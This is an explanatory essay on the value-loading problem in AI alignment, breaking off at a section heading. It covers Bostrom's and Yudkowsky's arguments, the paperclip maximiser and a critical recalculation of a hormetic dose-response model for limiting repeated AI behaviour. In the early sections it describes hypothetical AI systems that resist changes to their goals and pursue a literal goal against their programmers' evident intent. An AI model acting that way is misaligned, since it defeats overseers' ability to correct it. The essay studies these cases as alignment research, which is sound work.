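# The value-loading problem and safe limits on repeated AI behaviour

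## What value loading is and why repetition is part of it

The value-loading problem is how to give an artificial intelligence (AI) system human values, and how to decide which values those should be. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014) and spent most of a chapter on it. His book is about machines that would outthink people in nearly every field, but the problem also arises for weaker systems, because anyone who builds a program that acts on its own has to give it some standard of what counts as a good result.

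Part of that standard concerns repetition. One reminder about a dentist's appointment is useful, but forty are a nuisance, so a system that learns that reminders are good must also learn when to stop sending them.

### Two questions under one name

Bostrom starts with a problem of timing. A program too simple to understand people probably cannot represent anything like justice or happiness, so its programmers cannot define a goal in those terms. A program clever enough to represent such things may resist any change to its goals. Bostrom had already given the reason in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). An agent judges every option, including rewriting itself, by its current goal, and an agent that wants X can usually expect less X if it turns itself into one that wants Y. *Superintelligence 20*, a post from an online reading group on the book, adds that the programmers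 can't just leave the machine off until it understands people, because it would presumably learn the concepts it needs by running and interacting with the world.

In the book, Bostrom uses "value loading" only for the question of how to get a value into a system. He leaves the choice of value to the next chapter and calls it the more philosophical problem. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for both questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, does more or less the same in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he credits Bostrom with the term. He defines it as building superintelligences that want outcomes that are good for intelligent life over the long run. The wider sense suits the subject of repetition, since somebody has to decide how much of a thing is enough and the system then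 has to retain that decision.

Still, engineers could get one of the two questions right and the other wrong. They might install a goal perfectly and discover that it was a bad one, or agree on a good goal and install a crude copy. A commenter in the reading group divided the problem into three steps: finding out what people want, writing it down formally, and making the result the system's actual motive. Another replied that almost all the difficulty seemed to lie in the first two.

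Choosing the values is hard even apart from the engineering. Bostrom observes that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even a settled theory would have gaps. Hedonists hold, roughly, that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, but they have yet to agree whether two exact copies of one brain state amount to twice the pleasure. A machine able to copy minds or replay experiences would need to answer this question about repetition before it could act on the theory.

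### Why nobody can write the list

The most direct method would be a table that gives a value to every situation the system might meet. This works for tic-tac-toe because the board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, which makes at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Hardly any other problem of interest is that small, and Bostrom adds that the table would have to cover histories as well as states. Repetition makes these histories matter. If the value of an act depends on what the agent has done before, an agent that chooses among ten acts at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible histories, and each may need its own entry.

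So a rule has to replace the table. The standard form is a utility function, U, which gives a number to each possible outcome *w*. For each available action *a* the agent works out the expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) · U(*w*),

that is, it multiplies the worth of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest sum. The rule fits on one line because all the difficulty has gone into U. Suppose a programmer wants U to measure happiness. No programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms, and a dictionary definition only swaps one human word for several others. The definition has to end, Bostrom writes, in "mathematical operators and addresses pointing to the contents of individual memory registers". People underrate this job, he thinks, much as they underrate vision. The brain does an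 enormous amount of work to find the pepper jar in the kitchen, and its owner notices none of it.

*Superintelligence 20* quotes at length from a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that value loading is as hard as Bostrom suggests. Bostrom assumes that engineers will solve computer vision on the way to superintelligence, and Davis saw no reason why they should fail at ethics. He thought that understanding ordinary human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI, and a necessary one, since a machine that had no idea what people consider moral would be poor at manipulating them. As a minimal standard, he proposed choosing some admirable people who are now dead and instructing the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He specified dead people because the machine might tamper with the preferences of living ones.

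Current language models can discuss everyday morality at length although nobody coded its concepts by hand, which supports Davis on whether machines can understand morality. It doesn't settle how hard it is to make a machine follow the morality it understands. Davis finds it hard to see the technical difficulty in that step, while Bostrom thinks most of the difficulty is there. Bostrom grants that a superintelligence told to make people happy may understand perfectly well that its programmers did not mean putting electrodes in people's brains. But he argues that it would still pursue the goal they wrote, and would use its knowledge of what they meant only to achieve that goal.

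Davis's standard can also miss problems caused by repetition. Few admirable people would object to the making of one paperclip, and the ten-millionth clip is the same act as the first, but they would object to the resulting heap. A machine that applied the standard to each act separately could pass every time and still produce the heap, so the instruction would have to cover whole runs of behaviour as well as single acts.

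### Boredom and paperclips

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that even a small error in the values programmers give an AI could matter enormously. His first example is boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with almost all human values except this one would search for the best experience available, then replay it until the end of time, as far out into space as it could reach. Each replay would be as good as the last by the mind's own standard, but to a human observer the future would be close to worthless.

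The essay describes two companion cases. In one, a mind has the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this second case is possible. He claims that more than one kind of omission is fatal, but not that every omission is.

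Yudkowsky uses the trade-off between exploration and exploitation to argue against the view that any capable mind would have boredom because it is useful. An agent that wants the highest total has a reason to explore, because it may find something better than what it has. That reason weakens as the search goes on, since each new trial takes time and improves on the best find less and less often. Eventually the agent does better to stop looking and use its best option repeatedly. Human boredom makes people want novelty for its own sake. On his account, evolution produced it as an unconditional emotion, and most other agents would not need it.

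Some commenters on the LessWrong essay did not accept this. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the grand conclusion. One commenter argued that for a creature of roughly human brainpower, endless repetition probably means being stuck in a local optimum (a solution better than similar ones but not the best overall), so a capable agent would learn to avoid it. Yudkowsky gave a medium probability that an evolved alien species would have something like human boredom, and a low probability that a paperclip-making machine would. He gave little argument for these estimates, as another commenter complained.

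The point about local optima seems right, but it implies only that an agent will get bored with its methods, not with its goal. An agent that avoids getting stuck will try new factory layouts and new alloys, and keep using them to make paperclips.

Human boredom is also more selective than a general dislike of repetition. Yudkowsky remarks in *In Praise of Boredom* that nobody wants to get bored with breathing. People do want to get bored with the same level of a video game, and *Seq Rerun In Praise of Boredom*, a later summary of that essay, highlights that they don't want a new shade of pixels to make it count as a different game. So the limit on repetition differs from act to act, and any such limit depends on a rule for what counts as the same act.

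The paperclip maximiser is the best-known example of an act repeated without limit. In Bostrom's 2003 version, well-meaning programmers make a large mistake and build a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth, then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom then describes a subtler danger, a "false utopia" that people would now judge desirable but that has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. Yudkowsky's endlessly replayed experience would fit that description.

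In Bostrom's 2014 version, the machine starts out managing production in a factory, and its final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips made. Bostrom attributes some of the harm to the surplus clips and some to the factories and equipment the machine builds to make them. He notes that goals like this would have been harmless as limited objectives. Someone wanted the first clips, and the machine's hundredth act is of the same kind as its first.

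### What one number per act leaves out

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each paperclip. After *n* clips its total is *n*, and another clip always makes it *n* + 1, so stopping never scores higher than carrying on. Subtracting a fixed cost per clip doesn't change this if the cost is below 1. Discounting future rewards doesn't change it either, because a clip made in an hour still adds to the total, even if it counts for only 0.9 of a clip made now. A rising cost might stop the agent, but the limit would then depend on the price of wire, which has little to do with how many clips anyone needs.

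Economists have a pair of terms for what is missing. Total utility is the overall benefit from everything a person has had of some good, and marginal utility is the benefit that one more unit adds. Marginal utility usually falls as the units pile up. Henry and colleagues illustrate this with an office worker for whom five paperclips is the ideal number, and whose further clips only take up storage space and cost money to make. Simple figures show the pattern:

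| | 1st clip | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal utility | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total utility | 5 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

The total benefit peaks at 15 with the fifth clip. The sixth adds nothing and the seventh does harm, though the worker is still far better off with seven clips than with none. If the decline continues at the same pace, the *n*th clip is worth 6 − *n* and the total after *n* clips is *n*(11 − *n*)/2, which falls to zero at the eleventh. The agent could therefore be loaded with either the best count, five, where the total is greatest, or the safe limit, ten, beyond which the total is no longer positive. An agent that knew only the safe limit would make ten clips, five too many, and leave the worker with a total of 5 instead of 15.

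No single value per clip can reproduce this behaviour, because the agent would never stop if the value were positive and never start if it were negative. The five useful clips add 3 each on average, but that average is a poor estimate of what the sixth would add. The value has to depend on how many clips there already are, so the agent needs to keep count, either by remembering what it has done or by looking in the drawer. An agent that begins every task with no memory and no view of the drawer treats each clip as its first and expects it to add 5.

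The number of repetitions that do good depends on how far apart they are. A person who eats a whole pizza at one sitting gets less from each slice than from the one before. If they eat a slice every two hours instead, the value of the next slice drops after each one but rises again as hunger returns, so they can eat more slices before the slices start to do harm. Henry and colleagues cite a study of golfers that found a similar pattern, in which a round is worth less to someone who has played recently but regains its value after a while.

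A count limit caps how many times an agent may act, and a rate limit caps how often. Which one is needed depends on whether the effect of each act fades. Hunger returns, so an agent with a lifetime cap of six slices would refuse its owner food on the second day. Unused paperclips accumulate, so an agent allowed to make one an hour, which seems modest, would make 8,760 in a year. That is fine for an office that loses a clip every hour but far too many for an office that loses none.

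### How central are the limits?

Henry and colleagues call safe limits for repeatable behaviour "central" to the value-loading problem. There is a fair case for this, since both thought experiments above involve an act with no stopping point. They also find it plausible that every behaviour becomes harmful at some rate. Their examples are generosity, which ends when the giver has nothing left, and laughter, which can kill in excess. The problem is more pressing for software than for people. A person who does favours gets tired or runs short of money, and everyday morality can rely on those limits. But a program does not tire, and Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that an extra copy of one costs almost nothing beyond the hardware.

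Common training methods give the claim some further support. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the system's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Henry and colleagues object that this assesses single actions in binary terms. The usual method yields a graded score, so "binary" is not quite fair, but the score normally applies to one answer or one conversation, so a habit that does harm only over months could go unnoticed.

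Repetition needs separate attention because nobody can write a complete and correct utility function. Designers work with partial standards, and it is easy to leave out how often an act has already happened. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes future systems whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs", and a drawer with five clips in it is a state of affairs. If such a function were complete and correct, it would rank five clips above seven without any special device for limits.

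A larger weakness is that the limits do not help identify acts that are wrong the first time. Henry and colleagues give these acts a limit of zero, which means that the agent should never perform them, but somebody has to reach that judgement by other means. For a grave or irreversible act, nobody would want to find the limit by trying it at increasing doses. The limits also cannot correct two of the three minds in *Value is Fragile*, because a cap on the number of imaginary discoveries does not make any of them real. Even the mind without boredom could obey a cap on each experience by alternating between a few of them.

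Limits on repetition also leave conflicts between people unresolved. The figures in the table are for one office worker. If a neighbour loses 2 units of well-being to the noise each time the machine makes a clip, the combined value of successive clips becomes 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the best count falls from five to three (a fourth clip makes no difference). That answer assumes that the worker's gains and the neighbour's losses count equally. Someone who thinks the neighbour has a right to quiet would say zero, and someone who thinks the office has priority because it was there first might still say five. Fitting a curve to either person's well-being can't settle this, because the answer depends on whose interests count and by how much. Henry and colleagues accept that pleasure and pain are not the whole of value, and they present their method as a complement to others, including schemes in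 which the public deliberates about an AI system's principles. That more modest claim is sound, because a value system without limits on repetition is incomplete, but even perfect limits would leave most of the difficulty of value loading unsolved.

Proposals for where such limits should come from fall into five broad groups. Henry and colleagues would calculate them from a dose-response curve, in which a little of a behaviour helps and a lot of it harms, an approach they call hormetic alignment. Another proposal is to give the system goals it can satisfy, such as holding a target level or reaching a good enough outcome, although Bostrom argues that even a finite goal can leave a machine with reasons to keep going. Some researchers would leave the goal alone and restrict how hard the system optimises for it. Others regard "enough" as a human value that the system should learn from people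 along with the rest. Still others would place the limit outside the system's values, in rules and controls that hold whatever values it has learned.

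## Limits from a dose-response curve

Henry and colleagues propose to find the safe limit of an AI behaviour the way a pharmacologist finds a safe dose. They count each instance of the behaviour as one dose and use a mathematical model to predict how a person will feel after a single dose, a short course or a steady supply. The model comes from an earlier paper, *Behavioral Posology* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023), named after the study of drug dosage, which applied it to human habits with behavioural addiction in mind.

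The size of a dose is the potency of the act, added up over the time the act takes. In the paperclip example, every clip has a potency of 1 and takes equally long to make. All doses are therefore equal, and only the frequency and number of clips can vary.

### Pleasures and their after-effects

The psychology comes from opponent process theory, which Richard Solomon and John Corbit published in 1974. In this theory, a pleasant event sets off a quick, enjoyable a-process, followed by an unpleasant b-process that is weaker but lasts longer. Henry and colleagues give the example of someone eating a bag of sweets over a day. Each sweet brings a small rush, then a mild slump in which the person wants another sweet less. The craving returns as the slump wears off.

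If the next sweet arrives before the last slump has ended, the slumps add up and the person's baseline drops. Henry and colleagues call this shift allostasis. Physiologists use the word more broadly, for the way a body resets its targets to cope with expected demands. In one simulation, a person performs a behaviour once, at minute 40, and then begins to repeat it rapidly. By about minute 600 their mood has settled at a lower level, and it recovers only after they stop at minute 840.

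Hormesis is a pattern, familiar from toxicology, in which low doses of something help and high doses harm. Coffee may be an everyday example. On a hormetic curve, the best rate is at the peak, and the safe limit is the higher rate at which the total effect has fallen back to zero. Henry and colleagues equate this limit with the toxicologists' "no observed adverse effect level", but the two match only loosely, because at the safe limit there is substantial harm that the benefit only just cancels.

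To apply this to paperclips, the paper has to assume that a person's feelings after a behaviour track its marginal utility. It suggests this as a possibility and cites evidence that pleasure and usefulness engage similar pathways in the brain, which is thin support for treating the two as one quantity. The assumption already causes a problem in the sweets example, where the b-process covers both feeling slightly worse and wanting less. Someone who has had enough sweets may feel perfectly well, but the model would count their loss of appetite as harm.

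### The six equations

In the model, a substance passes through a chain of compartments, as a drug might pass from the stomach to the blood and then to the liver. The substance loosely stands for dopamine and similar chemicals. Six differential equations describe how the level in each compartment changes from minute to minute.

In the first, the dose drains away, halving in under a minute. In the second, whatever leaves the dose enters the a-concentration, which halves about every 35 minutes. In the third, whatever leaves the a-concentration enters the b-concentration, which takes nearly three hours to halve, so the b-process starts late and lasts long.

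The fourth and fifth equations turn these concentrations into effects on mood. Both use the Hill equation, a standard formula in pharmacology:

effect = Emax · C^γ / (EC50^γ + C^γ).

Here C is the concentration. The effect cannot exceed Emax, and it reaches half of Emax when C equals EC50. The exponent γ sets how steeply the effect rises. The sixth equation subtracts the unpleasant effect from the pleasant one to give H, the person's net hedonic state. Henry and colleagues measure H in hedons, their units of pleasure or pain.

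| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| D | size of one dose | 1 |
| kDose | rate at which the dose drains, per minute | 1 |
| ka, kb | rates at which the a- and b-concentrations drain | 0.02, 0.004 |
| ka,pd, kb,pd | rates at which the two effects fade | 1, 1 |
| kH | rate at which the net state fades | 1 |
| E0a, E0b | baseline effects when the concentration is zero | 0, 0 |
| Emaxa, Emaxb | largest possible pleasant and unpleasant effects | 1, 3 |
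| EC50a, EC50b | concentrations that give half the largest effect | 1, 9 |
| γa, γb | steepness of the two responses | 2, 2 |

The pleasant effect of a single clip starts at just under 0.5 and has mostly gone within an hour or so. With EC50b at 9.2, the unpleasant effect peaks at about 0.016 some 100 minutes after the clip. In total, the clip brings roughly 17 hedon-minutes of pleasure and 4 of displeasure, a net gain of about 14. These figures follow from the equations, though Henry and colleagues do not print them.

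The limit comes from the curvature of the Hill equation. If clips didn't interact, ten would be worth ten times as much as one and there would be no limit. With γ at 2, doubling a low concentration roughly quadruples its effect. The pleasant effect soon nears its ceiling of 1, while the unpleasant effect starts small and has a ceiling of 3. As clips come faster, the displeasure keeps growing after the pleasure has nearly levelled off. Henry and colleagues point out that without the fourth and fifth equations everything would scale in proportion and there could be no hormesis.

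The argument depends on adding up a single combined curve, as the code does. The published formula for total utility is instead a sum over separate doses, which makes it look as if each dose could be valued by itself.

### The balance at a steady rate

Suppose the agent makes *f* clips a minute and never stops. After a while each compartment receives as much as it loses. The average a-concentration is then D*f*/ka and the average b-concentration is D*f*/kb. Putting these into the Hill equations gives equation 9 of the paper:

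H = (1/kH) · [ E0a + Emaxa · (D*f*/ka)^γa / (EC50a^γa + (D*f*/ka)^γa) − E0b − Emaxb · (D*f*/kb)^γb / (EC50b^γb + (D*f*/kb)^γb) ].

Three of the parameters in the table, kDose and the rates at which the two effects fade, cancel out of the steady state. With the default values for everything except EC50b, the equation shrinks to

H = (50*f*)² / (1 + (50*f*)²) − 3 · (250*f*)² / (EC50b² + (250*f*)²).

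The first term is the pleasant effect and the second is the unpleasant one. At any given rate, the b-concentration is five times the a-concentration because b drains five times more slowly.

Henry and colleagues use two kinds of analysis. Behavioural Frequency Response Analysis varies the rate and plots the resulting steady state, so equation 9 is enough. Behavioural Count Response Analysis varies the number of clips in a batch. A finite batch has no steady state, so this analysis requires simulating the whole episode and adding up H over time.

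### A steady supply for the office

Henry and colleagues use the example of an office of ten people with a moderate amount of paperwork. In the first scenario, the office needs a steady 0.015 clips a minute, or roughly one an hour. They looked for parameters that would put the peak of the curve at that rate, changing only EC50b to keep the search simple. A higher EC50b means the b-concentration has to build up further before it does much harm, which raises both the best rate and the limit.

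The paper reports a best rate of 0.015 clips a minute and a limit of about 0.025, with EC50b set to 9.2. Equation 9 gives those results at 12.4, the value listed for the batch scenario, not at 9.2. The figures below come from putting each value into the equation.

| Clips per minute | Pleasant effect | Unpleasant effect (EC50b = 12.4) | Net (12.4) | Net (9.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
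| 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.117 | 0.083 | −0.006 |
| 0.015 | 0.360 | 0.251 | 0.109 | −0.067 |
| 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.080 | −0.184 |
| 0.025 | 0.610 | 0.608 | 0.002 | −0.338 |
| 0.050 | 0.862 | 1.512 | −0.650 | −1.084 |
| 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.993 | −1.993 | −1.996 |

At 12.4, the net effect peaks at a rate of 0.015 and reaches zero just above 0.025, as reported. At 9.2, the best rate is about 0.006 and the limit is about 0.009, so the rate the office wants would do net harm.

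Equation 9 uses average concentrations, whereas real clips arrive one at a time. Treating them as separate pulses changes the figures slightly but doesn't make the printed value correct, because at 9.2 a rate of 0.015 still gives a negative result.

Henry and colleagues also describe the limit as the rate at which the marginal utility of a new clip is zero. Under the definitions they borrow from economics, marginal utility is zero at the best rate, where total utility peaks. Beyond that rate, going faster lowers total utility, which reaches zero at the limit. An agent that took the description literally and sped up until marginal utility reached zero would therefore stop at the best rate, 0.015, before reaching the limit.

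The target rate of one clip an hour for ten people was an input to the model, and the fitting produced a curve that peaks at that rate. The model adds the shape of the curve around the peak, which determines the distance from the best rate to the limit. Henry and colleagues regard that distance as a safety buffer, since an agent that aims for the peak can overshoot somewhat and still do more good than harm.

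The six equations don't include how many clips have accumulated. Every effect of a clip fades within about a day, and at a steady production rate the net state stays constant. An agent making 0.015 clips a minute would score 0.109 all year, whether the office used every clip or none of them. The model suits consumables such as pizza better than objects that accumulate. A designer could choose a lower rate for an office that uses few clips, but would have to know the office's usage beforehand.

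### A batch of five

In the second scenario, the workload occasionally surges and the office needs five clips at once. The agent should stop as soon as another clip would have negative marginal utility, then wait for the person's state to recover. Henry and colleagues report a best count of five and a limit of twelve, with EC50b at 12.4.

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same paper, gives the same two values of EC50b and adds the code behind the simulations. By default the code leaves 50 minutes between clips in a batch, a rate of 0.02 a minute. With EC50b at 12.4, that is below the limit of 0.025 for a steady supply, so the agent could go on at that pace forever, the total would keep rising, and no number of clips would be best. A rough hand integration of the full model gives a total of about 71 hedon-minutes after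 five clips and 116 after twelve.

With 9.2 the same integration gives a very different curve:

| Clips in the batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, in hedon-minutes (approximate) | 14 | 26 | 34 | 38 | 39 | 37 | 0 |

The total peaks at five clips and returns to about zero at twelve, which matches the reported result. The simplest explanation is that the two printed values were swapped.

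The evidence for a swap is stronger in the steady case than in the batch case. No spacing can reconcile 9.2 with a best steady rate of 0.015. For the batch, neither version of the paper states the spacing used for the reported figures, and a shorter spacing could fit 12.4. Clips 15 minutes apart, for example, would give a peak at five and a limit near eleven.

The error matters to anyone who copies the numbers. An agent that used 9.2 for its steady supply would be too cautious and make about a third of a clip an hour, well short of what the office needs. An agent that used 12.4 for its batches, at the default spacing, would have no incentive to stop, which is the failure the method is meant to prevent.

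The default spacing also doesn't fit the story well, since a worker with a stack of papers to fasten would want all five clips immediately. Henry and colleagues call the batch a short, high-frequency burst, but at 50-minute intervals the fifth clip arrives three hours and twenty minutes after the first.

Recovery is also slow. After the fifth clip, the b-concentration takes about 14 hours to fall to a twentieth of its peak. If the workload surged again that afternoon, a second batch would start from a lowered baseline and the best number of clips would be smaller, even though the office would need them as much as before. Henry and colleagues analyse only the first burst.

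### How easily the limit moves

With both exponents at 2, a unit dose and no baseline effects, equation 9 leads to a short formula for the limit. Henry and colleagues do not give it, but the derivation takes only a few lines. Write A for (EC50a · ka)², B for (EC50b · kb)² and E for Emaxb/Emaxa. The pleasant and unpleasant effects cancel when

*f*² / (A + *f*²) = E · *f*² / (B + *f*²).

Dividing both sides by *f*² and cross-multiplying gives B + *f*² = E · (A + *f*²), and therefore

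*f*² = (B − E · A) / (E − 1).

For the office, A is 0.0004 and E is 3. With EC50b at 12.4, B is about 0.00246, so *f*² is about 0.00063 and the limit is 0.0251 clips a minute. With EC50b at 9.2, the limit is 0.0088, so raising EC50b by about a third nearly triples the limit.

When E is above 1, the formula has a solution only if B is larger than E · A. With the other parameters at their defaults, EC50b must be above 5√3, or about 8.66. Below that value, equation 9 is negative at every rate, and the agent should never make a clip. The default value of 9 is only just above this threshold. Lower limits are more sensitive to errors in EC50b. If EC50b is assumed to be 12.4 but is actually 10% lower, the limit drops by about a fifth, to 0.020. If it is assumed to be 9.2 but is actually 10% lower, the formula has no solution.

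The buffer in the office example is smaller than it looks for the same reason. The agent aims for 0.015 and estimates its limit at 0.025, but if the true EC50b were 10.2 instead of 12.4, the limit would be 0.015 and the agent would be operating exactly at it. The drainage rate of the b-process matters as much, because B depends on EC50b multiplied by kb. If the b-concentration took a little over four hours to halve instead of a little under three, no rate would be safe even with EC50b still at 12.4.

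Nobody knows these quantities for a paperclip, and hardly anyone has measured them for anything else. Henry and colleagues suggest starting with a reduced limit and raising it as confidence in the model grows. This would help with moderate errors, provided the designers have some idea of how large the error might be.

The threshold of 8.66 applies only to equation 9, which replaces separate pulses with their average. Because the Hill equation squares the concentration, averaging first makes a rare pulse look much weaker than it is. In the full model, a single isolated clip does more good than harm whenever EC50b is above about 4. At an EC50b of 8, equation 9 would rule out clip-making altogether, even though the first clip has a net value of about 12 hedon-minutes in the full model. A designer who relied on equation 9 for occasional behaviours could therefore ban useful ones, though this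 is a safer error than allowing harmful ones.

Knowing the best rate does not determine the limit either. If EC50a is 0.5 and EC50b is about 13.0, equation 9 still peaks at 0.015 clips a minute, and the limit is about 0.035. If they are 2 and about 19.0, the peak is again at 0.015, but the limit is about 0.022. An office manager could tell the designers how many clips people want, but that answer would fit both curves. To find the limit, the designers would also have to know how quickly things get worse past the peak. People have most reason to avoid that part of the curve, so they will usually have little experience of it.

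Changing the parameter kH makes the whole curve taller or flatter but does not move the limit. Henry and colleagues propose using it to distinguish behaviours that have the same limit but different stakes.

### Where the curve stops falling

The reward per clip in the previous section had no ceiling, which is why the agent never stopped. The modelled harm, by contrast, is limited. As the rate rises, the pleasant effect approaches 1 and the unpleasant effect approaches 3, so H approaches −2. H is already −1.99 at one clip a minute and is still −2 at a million, so a factory that had consumed a continent would score almost the same as one making a single clip a minute.

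Henry and colleagues say that their method accounts, in the extreme case, for mass extinction through overproduction. The illustration earlier in their paper does behave that way, because marginal utility keeps falling in a straight line and the total drops faster and faster. In the office table of the previous section, which follows the same pattern, the hundredth clip brings the total to −4,450. The six equations replace the straight line with a curve that has a floor, because they describe one person's mood and the model limits how bad that mood can get.

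If the agent treats the limit as a hard stop, the shape of the curve beyond it doesn't matter. But if the agent adds H to the value of its other projects, a project worth 3 hedons at every moment would outweigh the harm from any number of clips. An agent already making a clip a minute, about forty times the limit, would also gain almost nothing by slowing down a little, because H is already close to its floor. A designer who wants to use the curve for such trade-offs would have to remove the ceiling on the unpleasant effect or keep the limit as a separate rule.

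Other settings remove the limit entirely. If Emaxb is smaller than Emaxa, the net effect at very high rates is positive and the agent may produce as fast as it can. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that some curves stay positive at every rate, and say that designers will have to restrict the parameters to exclude these cases and those in which the behaviour is never worthwhile.

In an appendix to the preprint, Henry and colleagues describe a case they call triphasic hormesis, in which the behaviour helps at low rates, harms at moderate rates and helps again at extremely high rates. They warn that this "can lead to paperclip maximizer scenarios", but say it occurs for only a small subset of parameter values. Their example sets Emaxb to 1 and EC50b to 4.

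Equation 9 cannot produce that pattern with both exponents at 2, because the net effect can then change sign only once as the rate rises. For the values in the example, the net effect is negative at every rate and rises back towards zero without reaching it. The return to positive values must come from the simulation, which covers 4,000 minutes. At very high rates, both effects soon reach their common ceiling of 1 and almost cancel, but the pleasant effect reaches it first, and this early surplus outweighs the tiny deficit that follows. By a rough estimate, the total turns positive again near 0.1 clips a minute, and a longer simulation would raise that rate.

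Henry and colleagues note that any finite simulation makes a behaviour look better than it is, because it cuts off more of the slow b-process than of the fast a-process. The length of the simulation is therefore another setting that can create or remove a limit on the agent's behaviour. An agent that plans only a few days ahead could find it worthwhile to make clips at full speed, even though the same model of human feelings would have stopped it over a longer period.

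## From one behaviour to a database of values

An agent that only makes paperclips needs one curve. An AI office assistant might also order stationery, book meetings and send reminders, and nobody could fit a curve to every behaviour in advance. Henry and colleagues propose that people fit curves by hand for a few "seed" behaviours and that the agent works out the rest by comparison. They consider paperclip-making a good seed because it carries little risk and its costs and benefits are easy to count. Their value system would be a database of the curves' parameters, which grows as the agent encounters new behaviours.

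### The agent's loop

The procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, begins with a description of the agent's environment and a database of parameters for the seed behaviours. For as long as the agent is switched on, it repeats these steps:

1. It evaluates its environment and draws up a set of candidate actions.
2. It searches the database for behaviours similar to the candidates.
3. If it finds some, it gives the candidate parameters that depend on how close it is to them. If it finds none, it asks a person to suggest parameters.
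4. It simulates the candidate over a fixed period to find the best rate (or count) and the safe limit, and stores the parameters in the database.
5. It selects the candidate with the "optimal combination" of those two figures, carries it out for the length of the simulated period, and starts again.

Suppose the assistant sees loose papers and considers clipping them, stapling them or hiring a filing clerk. Clipping is already in the database. Stapling resembles clipping, so it gets similar parameters and a limit near 0.025 a minute. Nothing in the database resembles hiring a clerk, so the assistant has to ask.

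The paper leaves some of this open. It calls the candidates in the first step "optimal" although the agent has not yet consulted the database, so the agent must already have some other standard for what is worth doing. The database can then only filter the actions the agent has selected by that standard. The paper also gives no formula for the "optimal combination" in the last step. One action might do a lot of good but have a limit just above its best rate, while another does less good with a wide margin for error. Somebody has to make another value judgement about how much benefit to give up for the wider margin.

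The length of the simulated period also matters. Henry and colleagues simulated 4,000 minutes, or not quite three days, in their preprint. In that time, an agent working at the office's best rate would make 60 clips before it checked the office again. A shorter period would make the agent more responsive, but the after-effects of one round would then still be present at the start of the next, and Algorithm 1 has no step that carries them over. An agent that began every simulation with a fully rested person could finish a batch of five clips, run the loop again and conclude that five more would do good.

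Errors can also compound, because the agent stores its own estimates alongside the values people supplied. Suppose it places stapling near clipping and sets EC50b, the parameter that governs how soon the unpleasant effect builds up, 10% too high. It then places a third behaviour near stapling and a fourth near the third, adding another 10% error each time. EC50b has now risen from 12.4 to 16.5, and by the formula in the previous section the limit has risen from 0.025 to 0.040 a minute. Designers could prevent this by measuring closeness only from entries people had set, but the agent would then have to ask for help more often.

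### Placing a new behaviour

Henry and colleagues call the range of possible parameter combinations the "behavioural value space", and each behaviour is a point in it. The model has fifteen parameters, so trying ten values of each would mean 10¹⁵ combinations. They acknowledge that calculating the space in advance takes a lot of computing, and suggest varying only a few parameters, such as EC50b, which moves the limit, and kH, which changes how much is at stake.

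That would make the space manageable, but the best rate would then determine the limit. If only EC50b and kH can vary, every behaviour with a best rate of 0.015 a minute gets a limit of 0.025. The previous section described two such behaviours, and this limit is needlessly strict for one and unsafe for the other.

The paper suggests placing a new behaviour with standard machine-learning tools such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, or CentNN, which compares a new case with the centre of each known group. Either tool needs a description of the behaviour that leaves out its parameters, since the agent is still trying to find those. The description might cover the wording of the task, the software involved or the people affected, and each choice would make a different set of behaviours look alike. The paper doesn't say which to use.

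Henry and colleagues connect the database with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from examples labelled by a weaker one. The hope is that the stronger model will also handle cases too hard for its teacher. In their version, a weaker model and its human helpers would fill the database with varied behaviours, and a stronger model would extend the pattern to behaviours the weaker one could not classify. They compare this to training on synthetic data, where a few human examples seed a much larger set. They write in the abstract that hormetic alignment "supports" weak-to-strong generalisation, but in the body of the paper only that it "may work" there. The second claim is closer to the evidence, since they report no experiment with either kind of model. The stronger model would also have to correct its teacher's mistakes without discarding the limits its teacher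 got right, and a database of parameters doesn't show which are which.

Some behaviours will be unlike anything in the database. Machine-learning researchers call such cases out-of-distribution, and the paper proposes that clear ones raise an error and bring in a person. A simple statistical classifier could learn the threshold for raising the error. The paper also mentions linear probing, which retrains only the last layer of a neural network, and reports that it has outperformed fuller retraining on unfamiliar data. It acknowledges that deciding when to call a person is "a complex challenge".

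Near-identical behaviours that need different limits are a harder problem. Ordering a refill of vitamin tablets and ordering a refill of sleeping pills may take the same clicks, but the second needs a much lower limit. Henry and colleagues admit that the system may not distinguish behaviours that differ only in context. The alarm for unfamiliar behaviour would not help, because the sleeping pills would look familiar to the system. Henry and colleagues recommend using the safe limit rather than the best rate as the measure of uncertainty, but a bad match gives the agent the wrong limit too. A person who knew about sleeping pills could correct the entry if something prompted them to look at it.

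### A regulator for film recommendations

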